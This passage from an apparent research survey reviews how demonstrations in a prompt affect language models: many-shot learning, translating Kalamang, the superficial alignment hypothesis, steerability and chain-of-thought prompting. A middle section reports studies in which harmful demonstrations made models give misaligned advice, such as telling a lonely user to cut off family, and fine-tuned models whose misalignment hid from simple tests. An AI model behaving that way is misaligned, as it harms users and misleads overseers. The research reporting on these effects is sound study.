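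To test this, they restricted attention so that each demonstration could draw only on nearby ones, while the new input could still use all of them. Accuracy stayed nearly the same, so the model didn't need to combine distant demonstrations into one rule. Choosing demonstrations similar to the input also mattered less in long prompts. On a set of banking queries, its advantage over random choice fell from 51.5 points with one demonstration to 4.9 with 1,500. Lu and colleagues found something comparable in translation, where 50 demonstrations chosen for similarity to the test sentence did as well as 250 random ones.

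Looking up similar cases cannot be the whole explanation. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 demonstrations by label, accuracy fell by 25.7 points, which suggests that a demonstration is more useful when its neighbours have different labels. In larger models, some of the gain came simply from producing fewer nonexistent labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B made fewer of these errors as the prompt grew, even after their accuracy had levelled off.

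A model that copies the label of a similar example has taken new information from the prompt, so this is not pure elicitation, but the model has learned less than a general rule. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) separates tasks for which the most similar examples are enough from tasks that require a model to understand all the examples. The best models did well on the first kind with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, but many models got significantly worse on the second kind at only 16,000.

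Reasoning tasks do not fit the look-up account so well. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* that worked solutions to similar questions helped less than solutions to dissimilar ones. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B on geometry also rose from 66.2% to 73.1% as the number of worked solutions grew from 16 to 128. They interpret this as learning from the prompt. The results are good evidence against simple matching, but geometry is a familiar subject, and the solutions may have brought out methods that Qwen had already learned in training.

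### Whether the examples contain the skill

The content of the demonstrations can limit how much they teach. Sixteen film reviews with two possible labels can be labelled in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways, so the labels can distinguish at most 65,536 rules. A rule for judging any review would have to cover thousands of words, most of which don't appear in the sixteen. If a model classifies new reviews well, most of the knowledge it uses must come from its weights.

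Similarly, Salim and colleagues found that examples written only in Javanese or Sundanese, as instructions with answers, improved translation about as much as at least one of their two sets of sentence pairs. Text in a single language doesn't show which English words correspond to its own, so the models probably knew many of the correspondences already. The comparison slightly disadvantages the sentence pairs, because at equal length they contain only about half as much text in the target language.

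Even when the demonstrations contain everything a model needs to learn a skill, the model may have known the skill already. To show that it learned the skill from the prompt, an experimenter therefore needs a task that training could not have covered.

### Translating Kalamang from a prompt

Kalamang, a newly documented language with "virtually no web presence" (*Cartridges*, 2025), comes close to meeting this condition. In 2024 Tanzer and colleagues built a benchmark, *Machine Translation from One Book*, in which a model translates between Kalamang and English using a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred sentence pairs. Their results suggested that a model could learn to translate an unseen language from a reference grammar.

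A grammar book contains both explanations and translated example sentences, and the original benchmark did not separate their effects. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) did so by splitting the book into these two parts. The table gives chrF++ scores for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 100 test sentences.

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English | Length in tokens |
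|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 81,300 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 | 18,300 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 99,600 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 | 9,000 |
| Five sentence pairs chosen for each word of the test sentence | 38.9 | 33.4 | 800 |

The translated examples account for most of the book's benefit, although they make up less than a fifth of its length. Adding the explanations made no useful difference to translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than its examples alone, but this advantage shrank to 0.7 points when Aycock and colleagues laid the examples out more cleanly, with word-by-word annotations.

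The explanations on their own still doubled the score for translation into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to the Kalamang words they contain. Across their prompts, the share of the test set's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt predicted the score, but prompt length did not. The explanations gave no significant benefit beyond the vocabulary they added. This is persuasive for translation by one model, but grammatical information may still help with other tasks. When Gemini had to tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones, it did best overall with the translated examples and a list of grammatical features, such as word order, drawn from a database of languages.

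Nepali is a useful comparison because Gemini already knew it. Gemini scored 42.5 when translating from English into Nepali, both without demonstrations and with the translated examples from a Nepali grammar.

Gemini did learn something about Kalamang from the prompt, since it could hardly have known the words otherwise, but it learned mostly vocabulary. Its weights already contained the abilities to write English, match words across a pair of sentences and fit them into a new sentence.

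How much a prompt teaches also depends on the model. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, gave a small base model, Qwen3-4B, dictionary entries, sentence pairs and grammar passages for each test sentence. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to train it to translate other languages with the same kind of help. Its score for translating into Kalamang rose from 0.256 to 0.346 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the training had included no Kalamang. The model had become better at using the prompts, which were no more informative than before.

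Ordinary fine-tuning on reference translations raised the Kalamang score only to 0.286, and it made the model much worse on four other unseen languages. These results show that a model given a prompt full of material may score poorly because it is weak at using that material. They come from training, though, so they don't measure what demonstrations do to a fixed model.

### Sampling without demonstrations

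An experimenter can also remove the demonstrations and see whether the right answer ever appears. If a model answers correctly with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one correct answer in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of answering correctly on each try, a single try nearly always fails, but 128 independent tries include a correct answer about 72% of the time. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) proves that if each of k samples keeps the same probability of success p, cleverer ways of drawing them cannot raise this chance above k × p. Sampling can use a model's ability more efficiently but cannot create a new one, so correct answers that appear more often than luck would explain must come from an ability the weights already support.

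Researchers have mostly used this argument to study reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that base models already produced correct solutions within 128 or 1,024 tries, which suggests that the training largely made existing solutions more likely. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) supports this view by showing that, with a better sampling method and no further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B outperformed its reinforcement-trained version at almost every number of tries above one. There may be exceptions, since *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a gap between models at 64 tries that came from a small set of problems at the edge of what they could solve.

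The same comparison would work for demonstrations, but it must allow for lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no question, ten coin tosses include the right answer 99.9% of the time, so repeated sampling provides almost no evidence about ability on the film reviews. Even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct proof. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) therefore counts a question as within a model's capability only if p is above a threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. This is sensible, although the model's ability does not change fundamentally at the threshold.

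Failure is harder to interpret. If a model answers wrongly a thousand times, we can be about 95% confident that its chance of answering correctly with that prompt is below 0.3%, but it may still have the ability. The prompt may not have conveyed the task, for example if it gives a film review without indicating that "bar" is a permitted answer.

A low p also matters in practice, because someone has to pick the correct answer out of the samples. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) found that selection methods differed widely in how many of the correct answers they recovered. Demonstrations that raise p from 1% to 60% are useful even if they teach the model nothing.

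### Latent for which task, model and prompt?

Researchers can test this more firmly on models they have deliberately built with a hidden ability, because they know in advance what there is to uncover. With ordinary models, the evidence usually suggests a mixture of uncovered and newly taught abilities. In the Kalamang experiment, the meanings of the words were new to the model but it could already compose sentences, so its ability to translate Kalamang was only partly latent.

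The answer also depends on the model and the prompt used for comparison. Qwen3-4B got less out of the same Kalamang material before its extra training. If one demonstration helped Gemma with Tamazight by showing it the script, an instruction to write in Tifinagh might have produced much of the same gain without a demonstration. A claim that demonstrations uncovered a latent ability is therefore hard to assess without the exact zero-shot instruction and the model's success rate under it.

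## How do demonstrations set a model's style and conduct?

Most of the tasks so far have one right answer for each input. An open request, such as asking for advice about loneliness after a move abroad, has many acceptable answers, and demonstrations can influence which kind the model gives. Style is the length, layout and tone of an answer. Stated values are the views a model expresses when asked for them. Conduct is what the model does for or to the user, including whether it helps or refuses, whether its advice is safe, and which actions it takes if it controls software. A model's conduct can conflict with its stated values, as when it praises caution but recommends a reckless investment.

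### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Developers usually set all three by post-training. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, the long first stage of predicting ordinary text. Alignment, their word for the later training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write helpful answers, along with jokes, insults and lists of exam questions, and only has to learn which of these a user wants.

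If so, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues created LIMA by fine-tuning a LLaMa model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 varied questions with answers in a uniform, helpful style. Human judges then compared LIMA's answers with other models' on 300 new prompts. They found LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as that of OpenAI's DaVinci003 in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

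The judges gave an overall preference, which mixes style with content. LIMA's training set also included 13 harmful requests with full or partial refusals. In a smaller test of conduct, the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. The format therefore seems to have been easier to teach than the refusals. These results come from fine-tuning, as do any for an assistant trained on labels from Internal Coherence Maximization, so they are only indirect evidence about demonstrations in a prompt.

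### Comparing two models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They had a post-trained model answer a question, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the post-trained model's next token. They call a position unshifted if that token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

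When Llama-2-7b-chat answered 1,000 questions, 77.7% of its tokens were ranked first by the base model, Llama-2-7b, and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. The remaining 7.8% counted as shifted, slightly more than the 5 to 7% that the paper reports across three pairs of models. The shifted tokens were mostly greetings, connecting words such as "However", openings of lists, and words of apology or refusal. In an answer about dogs, the breed "Chihuahua" and its weight were unshifted. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and gradually less as it went on.

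These shares may understate the difference between the models, because the base model always continued text that the post-trained model had written and never had to begin an answer itself. A few tokens can also determine the rest of an answer. If 6% of a 200-token answer is shifted, that is 12 tokens, and one of them may be the "cannot" that turns help into a refusal. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) likewise found that the changes were mostly stylistic and concentrated in the first positions. But a seemingly stylistic opening such as "To find" led the model to answer step by step, which helped it reach correct answers more consistently.

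### Three demonstrations in place of post-training

If post-training mainly selects a format, a prompt should be able to select it too. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed text of 1,011 tokens that they put before every request to a base model. It begins with a system prompt that describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in general terms. Three demonstrations follow, in a style modelled on ChatGPT's. Each answer opens by engaging with the question, often continues with a numbered list, and ends with a short summary. In one demonstration, the user asks for ways to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer comforts the user, points out the ethical problem and suggests something constructive.

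The researchers collected 1,000 requests, 800 ordinary and 200 harmful. GPT-4 scored the answers to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and ChatGPT scored the answers to the harmful ones for safety. The last column is the average of all six scores.

| Model and prompt | Helpfulness | Factuality | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, no demonstrations | 3.05 | 3.14 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
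| Llama-2-7b, plain demonstrations | 3.32 | 3.56 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Llama-2-7b, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat (post-trained) | 4.10 | 4.26 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct (post-trained) | 4.36 | 4.29 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat (post-trained) | 4.50 | 4.54 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

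On the two stronger base models, URIAL scored higher on average than the post-trained versions. As with TriviaQA, the demonstrations could not have supplied the facts, so the rise in factuality is good evidence of elicitation. Some of the rise may occur because the judge model gives higher scores to well-organised answers, although people agreed with its choice in 87.8% of pairwise comparisons.

The safety score measures conduct, and plain demonstrations barely changed it. URIAL raised it from 1.97 to 4.29, but URIAL also added the system prompt and the morally sensitive example, so the restyling doesn't explain the whole increase. In a version with eight demonstrations, one of the five new ones concerned safety, and the score for Llama-2-7b rose to 4.97, while helpfulness fell slightly. Showing the model how to handle a harmful request probably mattered more than polite phrasing.

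### How large is the remaining gap?

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison on more models with MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades the answers to a question and a follow-up separately, each from 1 to 10. On first answers, Llama-2-70B again scored higher with URIAL (7.61) than after post-training (7.37). But Llama-3-70B scored 7.71 with URIAL and 8.96 after post-training, and the base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 with URIAL, against 8.96 for the post-trained version. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the URIAL score hardly changed while the post-trained score rose by 1.6 points, so results from 2023 models understate what good post-training adds.

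The gap was wider on the follow-up questions, where Llama-3-70B scored 5.09 with URIAL and 8.51 after post-training. Each of URIAL's demonstrations contains a single exchange, so they don't show the model how to carry on a conversation. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two exchanges, the follow-up score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, so part of the gap came from the lack of follow-up exchanges in the prompt.

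They also found that much of the apparent benefit depends on how the program picks tokens. Temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. URIAL uses a temperature of 0 and a penalty on repeated words. With these settings, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any demonstrations, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. A base model is sensitive to temperature because a small risk of error at each token adds up over a long answer. The post-trained model scored well at every setting. But temperature cannot explain the large gains in the table above, because Lin and colleagues used 0 for every prompt they compared.

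### What the model takes from the answers

Min and colleagues had found that random labels on film reviews did little harm. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on open-ended requests by separating the demonstrated questions from their answers. The table gives first-answer scores for Llama-3.1-8B. The six-demonstration prompt contains URIAL's three demonstrations and three more that the researchers chose by testing candidates on MT-Bench.

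| Content of the prompt | Three demonstrations | Six demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 4.48 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.83 | 6.98 |
| Each question with the correct answer | 6.95 | 7.81 |
| Each question with an answer to another question of the same type | 6.26 | 5.49 |
| Each question with the answer to a neighbouring question | 5.69 | 2.13 |
| Each question with an answer to a different type of question | 3.73 | 4.36 |

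With three demonstrations, the answers alone raised the score by 0.58 points, compared with 0.70 for complete pairs, as one would expect if the model mostly takes style from them. With six, the answers alone brought less than half of the gain, so the link between question and answer mattered more. Mismatched pairs were often worse than an empty prompt. The finding that labels hardly matter therefore does not carry over to open requests. A wrong label in a sentiment task is still a permitted output, but a long answer to some other question demonstrates an assistant that ignores what the user asked.

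Adding good demonstrations raised first-answer scores at first, but the scores levelled off at somewhere between 10 and 30 demonstrations, although the context window of Llama-3.1-8B had room for more than 200. Careful selection helped more, with a single well-chosen fourth demonstration raising the model's score from 6.95 to 7.61. Some of this gain may be overfitting, because the researchers used MT-Bench for both selection and testing, but the longer prompt also did better on a second benchmark. An early plateau is typical of recognising something familiar, in this case the manner of an assistant.

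Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning, using the same examples and the same base model for both. GPT-3's results did not allow such a fair comparison. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods gave nearly equal first-answer scores with up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning scored higher with more. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting scored higher with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match prompting's best score. Fine-tuning scored higher on follow-up questions in both models, even though the examples were single exchanges. Adding more demonstrations to the prompt made follow-up answers worse, perhaps because the model copied the one-exchange pattern too closely.

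### Is post-training superficial?

Critics of the hypothesis point out that scores on many tasks keep rising through long post-training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the hypothesis wrong because post-training has gone far beyond style, for instance by producing models that reason at length before answering. In one of its examples, a model's average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed only the post-training. The book still describes post-training as elicitation, and mainly disputes the idea that it brings out only a format.

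*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the dispute comes from undefined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". It proposes measuring how long a program must be to get a given performance from a model. In tests on SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, much shorter programs reached the same strong performance after post-training. This measure gives "superficial" a useful meaning, because an ability can be present in a base model and still take a lot of information to reach.

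But some changes go deeper than the choice of words. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared how base and post-trained models judge a text. The post-trained models still represented the text's properties, which fits the hypothesis, but post-training had altered weights in the early layers and how the models used the text when processing the question. These changes materially affected the quality of their judgements. URIAL's success is thus good evidence that a base model can already act as an assistant, but weak evidence that post-training changes only the choice of words.

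### Demonstrations in models that are already post-trained

A post-trained model has a default style before it processes any demonstrations. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of demonstrations in such models. They can bring out an ability on a task with a clear answer, or they can move the model away from its defaults towards something specific to the prompt, such as one person's opinions or writing style. The paper calls the second use in-context steerability.

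One study compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, giving each post-trained model the best of three prompt formats. On tasks that require steering, post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On general ability tests with demonstrations, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Post-trained models can still use demonstrations to show what they know, but they are often worse at adopting an unfamiliar pattern.

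Post-training can harm a model's predictions more than its accuracy shows. In one task, the prompt held up to 21 survey answers from one person, and the model predicted the next. Gemma's accuracy was 42.1% before post-training and 40.4% after. But its average loss, the negative log-probability of the person's real answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, so the typical probability of that answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. The post-trained model had become very confident in its own guess. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that strong priors are the cause, which fits the evidence that post-training makes some personas less likely at the start. When they instead post-trained the base models on series of examples from a common source, the resulting models usually matched the base models' steerability and sometimes exceeded it, so post-training does not have to reduce steerability.

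Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, found that models lost steerability, the ability to take a different view when instructed to, as training proceeded. They trained models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, and the models soon chose that side on nearly every neutral question. With more training, the models also became worse at answering from the other side when instructed to. In most of these failures, they could not identify which of two answers expressed the other side. Training them on this recognition task alone restored much of their steerability and mostly preserved their default preference for the trained side. The experiment measured stated values and used written instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about demonstrations.

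### Harmful examples and unrelated questions

Demonstrations can also change answers to questions that have nothing to do with them. Researchers first saw this kind of spread in fine-tuning. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that narrow harmful examples in a prompt can have a similar effect with no change to the weights. They explain it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and instructions that gave priority to the context made it stronger. (Long series of harmful dialogues can also weaken a model's refusals, but there the user usually wants help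 with a harmful request.)

In those prompts, the harmful answers appeared as demonstrations, followed by an empty slot for the next answer, so the model both had harmful text in its context and was invited to produce more of it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, separated these two factors. They put eight pieces of reckless financial advice in the prompt, either as an assistant's answers to users or, with the same wording, as documents to consult. They then put 64 questions, many about unrelated subjects, to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and repeated this with ten different sets of eight. Claude Opus 4.8 judged which of the coherent answers were misaligned.

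With the financial demonstrations, 30.6% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.6% with the documents. For reckless advice about extreme sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. The difference was about as large on the 35 questions furthest from money, physical risk, health and crime. One of the questions came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home after the demonstrations, but suggested learning a few phrases and meeting people after the documents. Human raters who did not know which condition each answer came from found similar rates, including 31.3% for the financial demonstrations and 0% for the documents.

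### Behaviour to continue or evidence to consult

Demonstrations differ from documents in several ways, so Liu and colleagues gave Gemini the same financial advice in different forms.

| How the prompt presents the eight answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as case reports | 0.8% |
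| Log of an assistant's earlier responses | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to imitate it | 52.3% |
| Documents, with an instruction to imitate them | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout made no difference by itself. Misaligned answers became common only when the prompt presented the advice as behaviour for the model to continue. Harmful content was also necessary. When the researchers replaced the documents with safe advice of the same length and kept the instruction to imitate, no answer was misaligned.

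The last two rows may simply show the model following instructions, since following a bad pattern on request produces bad answers. Liu and colleagues accept that this could explain them. The first row is harder to explain this way, because the prompt contained only examples and an open slot. Gemini still had to infer that it should continue in the same spirit, which it extended from investments to loneliness.

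In another test with financial advice, misaligned answers became less common once the prompt had more than eight demonstrations. The rate was about 40% with two, four or eight demonstrations, 27.4% with sixteen and 7.8% with sixty-four. Refusals became more frequent as the prompt grew. If each example simply added evidence for a reckless persona, the rate of misaligned answers should have risen. A long run of bad advice might make the harm easier to detect, but the researchers used a single series of examples, so the drop could also be due to differences in the content of the later ones.

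### Differences between models

Other models reacted much less than Gemini, or not at all. With financial demonstrations, 10.9% of Grok 4.1's answers were misaligned, and Kimi K2.5 showed a small effect only with demonstrations of false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in a short test with 32 answers per condition. Even if those answers were independent, zero out of 32 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%, so the test rules out an effect as large as Gemini's but could easily miss a small one. Older open-weight Qwen and Mistral models also showed no consistent effect, and mostly refused or became incoherent, in some cases with as many as 128 examples.

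Models also differ in which parts of the context they treat as their own behaviour. Liu and colleagues placed the harmful answers either in the assistant's earlier turns or in a software tool's output, and added an instruction to continue the pattern. Gemini's rate was around 45 to 52% in both places. Grok's was 35.2% with financial advice in the assistant's turns and 1.0% with the same advice in the tool's output. In Gemini, a system message that marked the material as untrusted evidence cut the rate from 40–56% to zero, though the attacks were fixed and not designed to get around the message.

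A tendency set by demonstrations depends on the prompt, but one set by fine-tuning stays in the weights. *Conditional misalignment* reports that common remedies, such as mixing in harmless training data, can make a fine-tuned model look safe on simple questions, while cues from the original training still bring out the bad behaviour.

### From answers to actions

The 64 questions in Liu and colleagues' main test range from personal wishes and philosophy to making quick money, so the answers are partly stated values and partly conduct, in this case advice to a user. A test with retrieved documents came closer to measuring conduct alone. Gemini answered questions about finance and sports using eight documents, some of them harmful. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of the finance answers and 2.6% of the sports answers were unsafe, compared with 18.8% and 54.5% when it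 included an instruction to follow the documents' example. The spread to unrelated questions was much weaker in this setting, and for finance it was not statistically significant.

Stated values can be a poor guide to conduct. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) instructed models to adopt a persona, such as an agreeable one, then gave them a personality questionnaire and behavioural tasks. The questionnaire answers reliably showed which models had received the instruction, but the models' risk-taking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) mostly did not. The study used instructions rather than demonstrations, but the same doubt applies to the yes-or-no persona tests of Bigelow and colleagues, which recorded only the models' stated views. Judging Gemini's text likewise cannot establish whether eight reckless answers in a prompt would make it act recklessly with a user's files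 or money.

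## Do worked solutions in the prompt improve reasoning?

A demonstration can show how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. For an arithmetic problem, the output then contains the intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, followed by the result. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the technique popular. Slightly shortened, one of their prompts looks like this:

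```
Problem: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have now?
Answer: Roger had 5 balls. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11.
```

Problem: A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. How many are left?
Answer:
```

In a standard few-shot prompt, the demonstration gives only the result:

```
Problem: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now?
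Answer: The answer is 11.
```

With the standard prompt, the model answered 27. With the worked solution, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

Written steps can help because a transformer performs a fixed amount of computation for each token. A model that answers immediately has to do both calculations before it produces a number. If it first writes "23 − 20 = 3", the 3 becomes part of the text, and attention heads can carry it into the next step.

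Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked problems by hand and tried them on five model families. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that typically take three or four steps, scores more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models, and the 540-billion-weight PaLM set a new record. But the gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion weights. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when the examples gave only answers. On single-step problems, worked solutions helped very little or lowered scores.

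Further experiments tested which part of the written text mattered. On GSM8K, demonstrations with only an equation before the answer hardly helped. Demonstrations with a row of dots as long as the equation scored about the same as those with answers alone, so the extra tokens alone do not explain the gain. Placing the steps after the answer did no better, which suggests the model has to write them first to benefit.

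### What mattered in a worked solution

If demonstrations taught a model how to reason, wrong reasoning in them should badly hurt its performance. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested this with text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems, rewriting every worked solution in the prompt in several ways. In one demonstration, two sisters have 32 and 42 chocolates and eat 35, which leaves 39. The table abbreviates the changed steps.

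| Worked solution | Steps in the chocolate problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | only the answer, 39 | 15.4% |
| Correct | 32 + 42 = 74; 74 − 35 = 39 | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps | 42 − 32 = 10; 10 + 35 = 45; 45 − 6 = 39 | 39.5% |
| Numbers in the wrong order | 74 − 35 = 39 in total; 42 left after eating 35 | 35.8% |
| Wording from another problem | the same sums, about the length of Patricia's hair | 32.8% |
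| Numbers from another problem | 19 + 31 = 50; 50 − 29 = 21 | 27.5% |
| Wording in the wrong order | the sisters eat before they have any chocolates | 25.8% |
| Numbers and wording in the wrong order | both changes together | 23.1% |
| Numbers and wording from other problems | both changes together | 11.0% |

The paper reports that prompts with invalid steps achieve over 80 to 90% of the performance with correct ones. On GSM8K, the model scored 39.5% with invalid steps and 48.5% with correct ones, a ratio of 81%. But it scored 15.4% when the examples gave only answers, so invalid steps produced 73% of the improvement that correct steps did, which is still a large share. The model also didn't imitate the bad reasoning. When it reached the right answer, its own steps were nearly always valid.

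To help, solutions had to be about the question and in a sensible order. When they used numbers and wording from other problems, the model often wrote about something irrelevant too, and it scored lower than with bare answers. But changing the numbers also changed the final answer, so the chocolate demonstration ended in 21, which is wrong, while the version with invalid steps still ended in the correct answer, 39. Some of the difference may therefore come from wrong answers and not from irrelevant steps.

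*Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022) reports similar tests on PaLM with 62 billion weights. The model scored 10.1% on GSM8K when the examples in the prompt gave only answers and 27.4% when they included worked solutions. Replacing the numbers in those solutions with Greek letters gave 25.7%, and using wrong equations such as 5 + 3 = 7 gave 24.4%. Keeping the equations but deleting the words around them removed the whole gain.

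Wrong steps reduced accuracy much more on another task, judging whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible. The worked solutions named the athlete's sport and the sport the action belongs to. When they named the wrong sport, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.0%, far below the 71.1% with examples that gave only answers. The method for a word problem is still recognisable when a sum is wrong, but the sports task consists only of comparing the two sports.

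Solutions from a different subject can help too. Kojima, Gu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), tested worked answers to common-sense questions as demonstrations for arithmetic. The gain was substantial when both tasks were multiple choice and much smaller when the answer formats differed. In both cases, an instruction to think step by step, without any demonstrations, worked better. Sprague, Yin and colleagues found in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) that having models write out their reasoning improved scores by similar amounts with and without demonstrations, and mostly on the same datasets. The exception was a task of allocating people to teams, where the last step was hard to describe in an instruction but clearer in an example.

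### Stronger models and a scoring error

Wang and colleagues also tested Flan-PaLM, whose training included worked solutions to these kinds of problems, and none of their changes affected it significantly. A model that already writes out its reasoning may have little to gain from examples of how to do so. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined this in post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

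They first found an error in common testing programs, which took the last number in the output as the answer and ignored the boxed answer. This lowered zero-shot scores most, because demonstrations led the models to end their output with the answer. After they corrected the error, the zero-shot prompt scored highest on GSM8K. Much of the apparent gain in reasoning had come from demonstrations leading the models to put the answer where the programs could extract it.

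With correct scoring, eight demonstrations usually worked about as well as none, or worse, whichever of seven methods the researchers used to choose them. Among weaker models, however, Llama 2 7B, the original Qwen-7B and Llama 3.2 1B improved significantly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have already learned these patterns of reasoning from training data. Solutions written by stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, generally worked better than the traditional ones but seldom beat the zero-shot prompt.

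In an error analysis by Cheng and colleagues, eight demonstrations changed many of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to GSM8K problems without improving them on average. The model got 183 problems wrong without demonstrations and 182 wrong with them, but only 91 of these were the same problems. Their conclusion that strong models tend to ignore the demonstrations is therefore too strong, although it is supported by their finding that replacing half of the tokens in the demonstrations with "XXX" often changed accuracy little.

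### Losses in reasoning models

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek describe a well-known reasoning model that they trained with reinforcement learning, largely on problems whose answers a program could check. They report that few-shot prompts consistently lower the model's performance, and advise users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format, without examples.

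The quality of the solutions could explain this. Guo and colleagues argue that human-written solutions often leave out reflection and checking, and that training on them can limit a model's performance. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) therefore used DeepSeek-R1's own long reasoning as demonstrations. For each question, they retrieved the most similar solved problems from a collection of 114,000. They tested three Qwen3 models and two smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output.

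Accuracy still fell in every case, and fell further with more demonstrations. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 16% with one demonstration and by as much as 35% with three. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell by 1 to 5% with one and 4 to 8% with three.

The researchers identify two causes. One is that a model fails to adapt the demonstrated method. In their example, the new problem asks for ways to choose chairs from a row of 16 without choosing three in a row. The demonstration solved a problem about forbidden pairs, and the model wrongly ruled out any two adjacent chairs.

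The other cause is that the model treats two similar questions as the same and copies steps from one to the other. The example here is less convincing. The model had to arrange the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22, and it borrowed from the demonstration the idea of two groups of digits that each add up to 18. The paper counts this as an error, but the idea is correct, even if the model had no good reason for it. The digits add up to 36, and the sums at the odd and even positions must differ by a multiple of 11, which is possible with these digits only if both sums are 18.

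### Attempts to repair the loss

Demonstrations can mislead a reasoning model at two points, which Wang, Liang and colleagues separate with an equation:

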